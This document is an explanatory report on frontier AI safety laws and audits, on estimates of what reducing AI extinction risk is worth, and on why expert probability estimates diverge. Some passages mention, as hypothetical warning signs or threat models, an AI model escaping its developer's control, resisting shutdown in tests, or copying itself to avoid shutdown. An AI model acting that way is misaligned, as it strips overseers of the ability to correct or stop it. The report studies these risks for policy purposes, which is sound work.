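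Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California will regulate auditors but not require audits, and its register will open a year after the Illinois requirement takes effect.

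The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and they include a model escaping its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, then explains each failure and recommends improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state.

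The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. A company that expected to earn more than that by releasing a model early might pay the fine. It may worry more about the published report, because customers, insurers and other governments can read it.

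### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on safety checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check the monitoring as well, and a committee of independent board members is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

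The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the accord's wording. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or specify how they should test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four promises includes publishing the results or giving them to the government. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards among themselves, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the promises into law later.

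| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor or regulator | Who pays | What it checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market (proposal) | The company, from regulators the government has licensed | The company | Whether the company meets the government's targets | The regulator acts against the company; the government can withdraw the regulator's licence |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment, from organisations the state has designated | The company may pay | The risks of a system or model | No automatic penalty |
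| California AB 1405 | The company, from registered auditors | The company may pay | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The auditor tells the company and may suggest remedies |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company, subject to tests of expertise and independence | The company | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | A public report, and possible fines |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Whether the company's own controls work as intended | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

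In every row, the company chooses its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. A legislature could change this without creating a public institute. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. Illinois could raise those fees, use them to pay the auditors, and assign an auditor to each company.

Even honest auditors would face a harder problem, the lack of standards. Accountants can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but nobody has written comparable rules for a safe frontier model. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without objective standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards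 are available".

For now, auditors can mainly check whether a company did what it said it would do. If a developer's plan promises to test each new model for hacking skill before release, an auditor can confirm that the tests took place and that the results reached the right people. But the company may still pass an audit under the Illinois law or the accord if the tests are too easy. Such audits are useful against companies that break their promises, but offer little protection when a company's plan is inadequate.

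The Chamber's objection is a reason to write better standards, but waiting for them before training any auditors would waste time. A public institute could write the standards, but the accord leaves that to the companies. The federal government may take a larger role later, since the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

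## What the size of the risk implies about who should pay

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks the United States alone should spend at least 1% of its output each year on reducing the danger from AI. That is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026). By comparison, the Alignment Project has raised £27 million. If Jones is anywhere near right, donors can't supply the money, so governments would have to raise it.

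### What people would pay to avoid a 1% risk

US agencies that write safety rules usually value a statistical life at about $10 million. The figure describes how much people would pay to reduce small risks, not what anybody would pay to save a particular person. If 100 people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million and could expect to save one life.

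Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this $10 million value to extinction risk. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each person. US output per head is about $86,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output. She could pay gradually, since she is protecting all the years she has left. Over 20 years, she would pay $5,000 a year, about 6% of output per head.

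Jones considers 1% a conservative estimate of the risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He assumes that people care only about their own survival, so his argument doesn't depend on any duty to future generations.

Jones compares the danger with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity to limit the deaths. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that people would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44%.

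The comparison with Covid-19 is less helpful on who should pay. Many people went out less in 2020 without government orders because this lowered their own chance of infection. People might be just as willing to pay to reduce the risk from superintelligence, but individuals can't lower their own risk by staying at home or buying something.

The $100,000 is also the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk, so it doesn't determine how much to spend. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 to her, and one that left the risk unchanged would be worth nothing, however great the danger. Jones therefore has to estimate how much the spending would reduce the risk.

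### Jones's model

In Jones's model, people divide their output between consumption and reducing the risk. They do this for a fixed period, usually ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If *s* is the share of output they spend on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. The risk is 1%, or 0.01. The value of life is $10 million, or roughly 180 times annual consumption per person, which was about $56,000. Multiplying 0.01, 0.01 and 180 gives 0.018, and Jones concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

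Jones then makes the model more realistic by having each extra dollar reduce the risk by less than the one before. In his baseline case, money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. He calculates that people should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The table gives Jones's results for several other assumptions. The last two columns are calculated from his figures, using output of $86,000 per person and a value of $10 million per life. The bottom row uses $30 million per life, because Jones triples the value of survival when he includes a future generation.

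| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains | Cost per person over ten years | Value per person of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% | $136,000 | $33,000 |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | $51,000 | $7,000 |
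| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | $62,000 | $7,000 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | $254,000 | $132,000 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it.

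These results seem too high. In every row of the table, people would pay more than the extra safety is worth to them. Removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, yet in the baseline case each person would pay $136,000 to remove a third of it. Jones appears to have mixed his units. He measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as one unit, which makes the benefits about ten times too large relative to the costs. The simpler formula has the same problem, because its 1.8% is a share of one year's output spread over the whole decade, or about 0.18% a year. The figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper, but Gilson reported nearly the same averages in January 2026.

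With consistent units, the baseline case gives a very different answer, that selfish people who accepted its assumptions would spend nothing. Spending a year's GDP would cost $86,000 a person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to each person. Even the first dollar, which reduces the risk most, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

This doesn't show that large budgets are wrong, because the effectiveness figures are guesses. It is more useful to ask how much a given sum would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,600. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.09 percentage points, or about a twelfth of the total if the risk is 1%. A single payment of $1 billion would cost about $3 per American, and would have to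 lower the risk by 3 in 10 million. Both calculations leave out the benefits to foreigners and future generations.

A good research programme could plausibly pass the $1 billion test, though nobody has measured how much any programme reduces the chance of extinction. The test for $310 billion a year is much harder, partly because there are too few good researchers to use that much money quickly. Someone who agrees with MIRI that alignment research is moving far too slowly can believe the risk is enormous and still see little point in a bigger research budget.

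### The judgement-proof problem

Companies have their own reason to prevent disasters, since victims can sue them. But a court can't collect more than a company owns. Economists call a company judgement-proof when it could cause more harm than it could pay for.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. Suppose a precaution would cost $20 billion and halve the risk. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the company at most $500 million in expected liability, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it.

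$100 trillion is a low figure for the harm from extinction. The lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, come to $3,400 trillion. After extinction, no one could sue for damages, because no victims or courts would remain.

A company worth $1 trillion is now plausible. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026, and estimates of the company's value ran as high as $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks and that the company can't be sure of preventing them. But investors have little reason to demand better terms because of this risk. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform the same if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them can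 therefore ignore the risk of extinction.

Liability still works for smaller harms. The same company would pay in full for a $10 billion disaster, so it has good reason to prevent one. An insurer that covered such disasters could charge careful companies less. Some precautions against ordinary accidents, such as limits on what an AI agent may do without permission, might also make a catastrophe less likely.

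The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to extend liability to the larger risks by adding punitive damages when a company causes a smaller, linked harm. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage, and experts think there would be about 1,000 incidents like this for every $100 trillion catastrophe. A court could add $100 billion to the damages for each incident. The company could pay this, and over many incidents it would bear the full cost of the risk it had created.

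Trout objects that such damages might be unconstitutional in the United States, and that courts would have to guess how closely a small harm was linked to a catastrophe. He suspects companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. There may also be no warning incident before the catastrophe.

Trout prefers the advance fee he proposed for large training runs. Governments already provide some cover against terrorism and nuclear accidents when private insurers can't bear the whole loss. Governments will probably have to help the victims of a major disaster anyway, so they might as well charge for the risk beforehand. But Trout notes that governments are judgement-proof against extinction. No state could compensate anybody afterwards, so a fee for this risk is useful only if it makes developers more careful or pays for prevention.

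### What donors, companies and governments spend

Donors spent a little over $100 million worldwide on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that appears in DT Next's *Future-proofing*. That is about 0.03% of what Jones thinks could be justified in the United States alone. McAleese used grant databases, so his total leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams and may also miss unrecorded private gifts.

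Companies reveal less about their spending. Anthropic didn't disclose how much it had spent on safety research in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But the company has published a partial measure. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

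Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for outside evaluators to monitor such figures in future.

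According to its prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. If 6% of that $5.93 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing for safety in six months, not counting researchers' pay. The true figure could be quite different, because the 6% comes from a single week and may not apply to all of that computing. Still, one company may now spend several times as much on safety as all the world's donors did in 2024.

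Britain offers the clearest recent figure for government spending. On 24 October 2026 it promised AISI an extra £120 million (about $160 million), The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over four years, that would be £30 million a year. AISI is already the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates frontier models, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. The £120 million excludes AISI's existing budget, and some of it will presumably pay for work on hacking and other present dangers.

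The extra money is part of a package of about £600 million, most of which has little to do with controlling superintelligence. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, £130 million for cyber defence and £60 million to invest in companies working on robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing. Counting the whole £600 million as safety research would exaggerate Britain's contribution several times over.

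All these sums are small compared with the cost of building more capable systems. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. AISI's extra money would have paid for about three days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026.

People often express the imbalance as a ratio, which depends heavily on what they count. Tom Barnes, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimated that the world spent $250 on making AI more capable for every $1 on making it safe. He said in Future of Life Institute's *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World* that he had compared about $100 million of philanthropy in 2023 with about $25 billion of investment in generative AI. He left out safety spending by companies and governments. He guessed that the spending ratio inside the frontier companies was about 100 to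 1. Anthropic's 6% implies a ratio of about 16 to 1 for its research computing that week, though Anthropic has long emphasised safety and may not be typical.

### Whether a large bill has to be a public one

If researchers could make good use of $310 billion a year, governments would have to raise most of it. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to fund five months of that spending. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $310 billion would be between 4% and 5% of its budget.

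The next few billion dollars could come from private donors. Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their shares to charity. If charities owned 1% of a company worth $2 trillion, they would hold $20 billion in shares, about 200 times what donors spent on existential risk from AI in 2024. The charities might spend the money on other causes, and the shares might lose much of their value before anybody sold them. But a shortage of private wealth isn't a good argument for public grants on the scale that governments have offered so far.

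Governments can also make companies pay without spending much themselves. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI developers use and funding safety research with the proceeds. Alternatively, a law could require developers to devote a minimum share of their research computing to safety. A 30% share of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would have been about $1.8 billion in six months, more than ten times AISI's extra money. Safety research competes with model development for computing and skilled staff, so such a law might also slow progress in capabilities. But companies would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety work, and officials would need enough expertise to catch them.

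The size of the stake helps answer one objection to public spending, that each country will wait for others to pay. Britain has nearly 70 million people. At the American value of $10 million per life, AISI's extra £120 million would be worthwhile for Britain alone if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 4 million. But an ordinary donor who values her own life at $10 million would gain only $2.50 from the same reduction in risk, so she would have to care about other people to give much more.

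A large stake also makes mistakes more harmful. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion to Americans, and raising it by the same amount does them $340 billion of harm. Suppose a public programme costs $50 billion and has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 40% chance of raising it by that amount, perhaps because its research helps developers build more powerful systems. The expected benefit is $68 billion, which is more than the programme costs. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the expected benefit falls to $34 billion, which is less than the programme costs.

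The same arithmetic applies to a foundation's mistakes, and to a government that wrongly decides to do nothing. But a small grant that turns out badly is easier to stop than a $50 billion programme with thousands of employees. Officials could start with modest programmes and expand them as they learn what helps. This would be a poor plan if superintelligence were only a year or two away, because officials might not learn enough before they had to decide.

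## How disagreement about the probability bears on public action

Jones treated a 1% chance of disaster as a cautious assumption. The median AI researcher now puts the chance at 10%, while the median member of a group of proven forecasters put it below 0.5%. An official weighing the cost of safety research against its benefits needs an estimate of this chance, but the medians of the two groups she might ask differ by a factor of about 25.

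### What researchers and forecasters say

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led a large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that researchers in the first round gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

In the 2023 survey round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. They asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. They asked a second group how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause that outcome, and a third group the first question with a limit of 100 years.

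AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026. It had invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the first version rose from 5% to 10%. The average was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across all three versions, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament put similar questions to specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers put participants in teams and offered prizes for accuracy, expecting the two groups to converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they mostly did not.

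The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Experts answered once assuming that AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming that it would match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

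| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same as the first row, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same as the first row | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
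| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

The figure in the second row is twice the figure in the first, though it should be no higher, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers.

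People often quote these figures loosely. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the researchers' median as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), but the question they answered also covers futures in which people survive without power. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made the much stronger claim that the chance of extinction within the next decade is above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but their examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which the world economy would survive.

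Individual estimates differ far more than the medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Bengio's is 20%.

### Why more evidence hasn't closed the gap

After the tournament, the institute tried a slower method, bringing together 22people, some worried about AI risk and some sceptical of it. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for events in the next few years that would bring their estimates closer, such as an evaluator finding that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. One of the most useful events they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by about one point. Neither side changed its estimates much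 during the exercise.

The two groups agreed more closely about the distant future, so part of their dispute is about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

Experts and superforecasters also agree about much of the near future. Both groups expect AGI around the middle of the century, with medians of 2050 and 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They give a 70% chance, against the experts' 62%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The two groups could therefore see the same accidents and still disagree about whether a later one could kill everybody.

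Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely because she expects governments to intervene can't use that low estimate to argue against intervention.

Other critics doubt that the estimates mean anything. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, points out that making a lethal virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced piece can ruin it. Arguments like his can lower the estimate for one route to extinction, but they don't rule out routes that nobody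 has thought of, which worried researchers expect a superintelligence to find. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the danger and, in the same interview, that 10% within a decade didn't seem unreasonable (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

Larger surveys won't help much either, because the main problems are who answers and how they read the question. Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that people who have thought more about AI risk tend to give higher figures,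 but it's unclear whether studying the danger worried them or they studied it because they were already worried. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to a version of the first question fell between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but that mostly reflects who goes to such events.

Examples can change the answers even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events for comparison.

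### Risk and ambiguity

When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematicians put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 60–80%. Others thought the chance was low, and a third group said too little was known to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

That third group was describing what Hagemann, following Frank Knight, called uncertainty and economists also call ambiguity. Hagemann took it as a reason for restraint, but the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that unknown odds can sway a choice either way.

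Ellsberg imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black. If yellow also wins in both bets, most prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first suggests that black is less likely than red and the second suggests that it is more likely. People seem to be avoiding the bets whose odds they don't know.

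An official faces an unknown chance of disaster whether or not she funds safety research. She could act on her own best estimate of that chance, as many decision theorists advise, or use a rule that doesn't need a single estimate.

### Three rules for one programme

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a safety programme. Call the chance of an AI catastrophe *p*, and suppose that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The programme would cut *p* by 1% of its value, so if *p* were 10%, it would fall to 9.9%. The benefit is then

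0.01 × *p* × $100 trillion = *p* × $1 trillion

and the programme breaks even when *p* is 0.1%. Suppose credible estimates run from 0.01%, near the figure for LeCun, to 10%, the researchers' latest median. The benefit could be anything from $100 million to $100 billion.

| *p* | Expected cost without the programme | With it, if it works | With it, if it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $11.01 billion |
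| 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 1% | $1,000 billion | $991 billion | $1,002 billion |
| 10% | $10,000 billion | $9,901 billion | $10,011 billion |

The last two columns include the programme's own cost.

Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If the official gives even odds to the two extreme values of *p*, the average is about 5%, and the programme has an expected benefit of about $50 billion at a cost of $1 billion. The programme is worth funding even if she gives the 10% figure a much lower chance of being right, as long as that chance is above about 0.9%.

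The result depends partly on the method used to combine the estimates. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which gives a very high estimate less influence than the ordinary average does. The geometric mean of 0.01% and 10% is the square root of their product, or about 0.3%. At that probability, the programme would still bring roughly $3 billion of benefit.

The maxmin rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out formally in 1989, requires no weights. It compares each option's worst expected result across the credible probabilities. The worst case is *p* = 10% whether or not the government acts. At that probability, the expected cost is $10,000 billion without the programme and $9,901 billion with it, so under this rule the government should fund the programme.

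The choice depends on whether the official applies the rule to total results or only to the programme's net benefit. If she considered only net benefit, the programme's worst case would be a net loss of $900 million at *p* = 0.01%, and doing nothing would look safer. But she would then be guarding only against wasted money and ignoring the catastrophe.

Under the third rule, a demand for proven harm, the government waits for evidence that the danger is real before it spends anything. It would not fund the programme, since nobody has shown that *p* is above 0.1%. This is often a sensible way to treat new products, but it can't work for extinction, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Under a softer version, the government could accept warning signs as proof, such as a model that resists shutdown in tests, but people would have to agree beforehand on how alarming each sign was.

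### When the programme might backfire

Safety research can also make AI more powerful, so suppose the programme might raise *p* by 0.1% of its value instead of lowering it. If that happened at *p* = 10%, the expected cost would be $10,011 billion with the programme and $10,000 billion without it. If the official considers it credible that the programme is certain to backfire, she should now refuse it under the maxmin rule, even though the possible harm is a tenth of the possible benefit.

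The expected value barely changes. If the two values of *p* are equally likely, the programme remains worthwhile unless its chance of backfiring is above about 89%.

The maxmin rule is so strict here because the official has set no limit on how likely a backfire could be. If she could rule out a backfire probability above 90%, the rule would favour the programme again. She could gather evidence for that limit without learning anything about *p*, for example by having outside researchers judge whether early projects had mainly helped developers build stronger models.

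Under minimax regret, another cautious rule, an official picks the option that could fall least short of the best available one. Refusing a programme that would have worked costs up to $99 billion in lost benefit, while funding one that backfires costs up to $11 billion, so under this rule she would fund it. An official who wants to be careful therefore still has to decide which mistake she most wants to avoid.

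### Finding out first

The government could study the probability before spending the money. Suppose the programme certainly works, and that *p* is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. If the government funds the programme without finding out which, it either loses $900 million or gains $99 billion, for an average gain of $49.05 billion. If it could learn the true value first, it would spend only when *p* was 10%, and gain an average of $49.5 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth $450 million.

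That is a lot of money for a study, but no real study would provide perfect information. If waiting for the result reduced the programme's benefit by more than about 0.9%, the loss would exceed the value of even perfect information. Officials could avoid this loss by starting the programme and the study together.

The study is worth more to somebody who is close to rejecting the programme. An official who gives the 10% figure a 0.9% chance of being right can hardly decide whether to support the programme. Perfect information would be worth about $890 million to her, so she has more reason than the worried official to pay for forecasting research.

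Learning whether the programme works can be worth even more than learning *p*. If the two values of *p* are equally likely and the programme has a 20% chance of backfiring, knowing in advance whether it will is worth about $1.2 billion. That official would do better to fund a good evaluation of safety research than another survey of opinion.

### The White House claim of 2016

Under some conditions, nobody needs to know *p* to choose a policy. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, relied on this idea when it called the right near-term policies almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. Under these policies, officials would work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, learn from these how to handle larger ones, and invest in research on longer-term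 capabilities and how to manage them.

The argument works for any programme whose ordinary benefits cover its cost. If the $1 billion programme also prevented $1.2 billion of accidents with existing AI systems, it would be worth funding even at *p* = 0. Much research on reliability could pass this test. Research on shutting down a system far smarter than its operators probably couldn't. Nobody has such a system yet, so the value of the research depends almost entirely on *p*. The claim was therefore imperfect even in 2016, though such research was cheap enough for officials to fund some of it as a precaution.

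The report also supported federal research to advance AI, which looks attractive if the danger is imaginary but may be harmful if it is real. The 2026 expert panel's median forecasts imply that a catastrophe this century would be about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, *p*, can change whether an expensive measure is worth taking. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause in frontier development would cost $1 trillion in lost output and cut *p* by a fifth. If a catastrophe would cause $100 trillion in losses, the expected benefit of the pause would be *p* × $20 trillion, so the pause would break even at *p* = 5%. The benefit would be $2 trillion if *p* is 10%, but only $2 billion, far less than the cost, if *p* is 0.01%.

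The claim also depended on there being enough time. According to the report, machines were very unlikely to match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years. President Obama made a similar assumption in an interview that MIRI quoted. He thought it was wise to watch for signs of general intelligence, and expected that if it took 30 or 50 years to arrive, a later generation would see it coming and work out what to do.

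In the 2016 survey, researchers thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. By the 2024 survey, the date had moved to 2042, according to Portfolio. The forecast also depends on wording, since the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. But an official who accepts 2042 as even a reasonable possibility can't leave the matter to later generations. And if recursive self-improvement becomes visible only after it has begun, as AISI warned, watching for signs of it won't give her much notice.

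### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

Lawyers and economists worked on similar problems before AI became a political subject. Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments should use cost-benefit analysis for dangers such as asteroids and risky physics experiments, even when the figures are rough. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered a conservative estimate, so a 1 in 10 million chance of it would have an expected cost of $60 million.

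Posner also suggested working backwards from what a government already spends to the probability that would justify the spending. If AISI's extra $160 million reduced *p*, the probability of a $100 trillion loss, by 1%, it would be worthwhile for the world at any *p* above 0.016%. Voters could find it easier to judge whether *p* is above that threshold than to estimate *p* directly, although nobody knows whether the money will reduce *p* that much.

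Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has also worked in government, takes a more cautious view. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he argues that expected value alone can give too little weight to catastrophe, and that governments may reasonably pay extra to insure against it. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can make sense to eliminate the worst case, provided that doing so doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. A modest research programme easily meets the condition on cost, but the condition on new dangers is harder to meet, because safety research might speed up AI development and halting development might lead to war. He criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle because they forbid both action and inaction when each carries dangers.

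Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, showed why rare disasters can account for most of the expected cost of a risk. Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1% chance, and each loss ten times larger is five times less likely. The expected costs of losses of $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion are then $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion. Most of the danger comes from the largest loss, which somebody who studies only ordinary accidents will miss. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If each larger loss were 20 times less likely, the expected costs would be $10 billion, $5 billion and $2.5 billion, and ordinary accidents would matter most.

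Weitzman argued in 2009 that people who have few past disasters to learn from should expect fat tails, because they can't rule out the worst outcomes. In his model, the expected loss could be infinite. His fellow economist William Nordhaus objected that an infinite loss requires people to put unlimited value on avoiding extinction, when they accept small extra risks of death all the time. If they value it at a finite amount, such as $100 trillion, the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman's argument is still a good reason to doubt an official who leaves extinction out of her estimate because she has no data about it.

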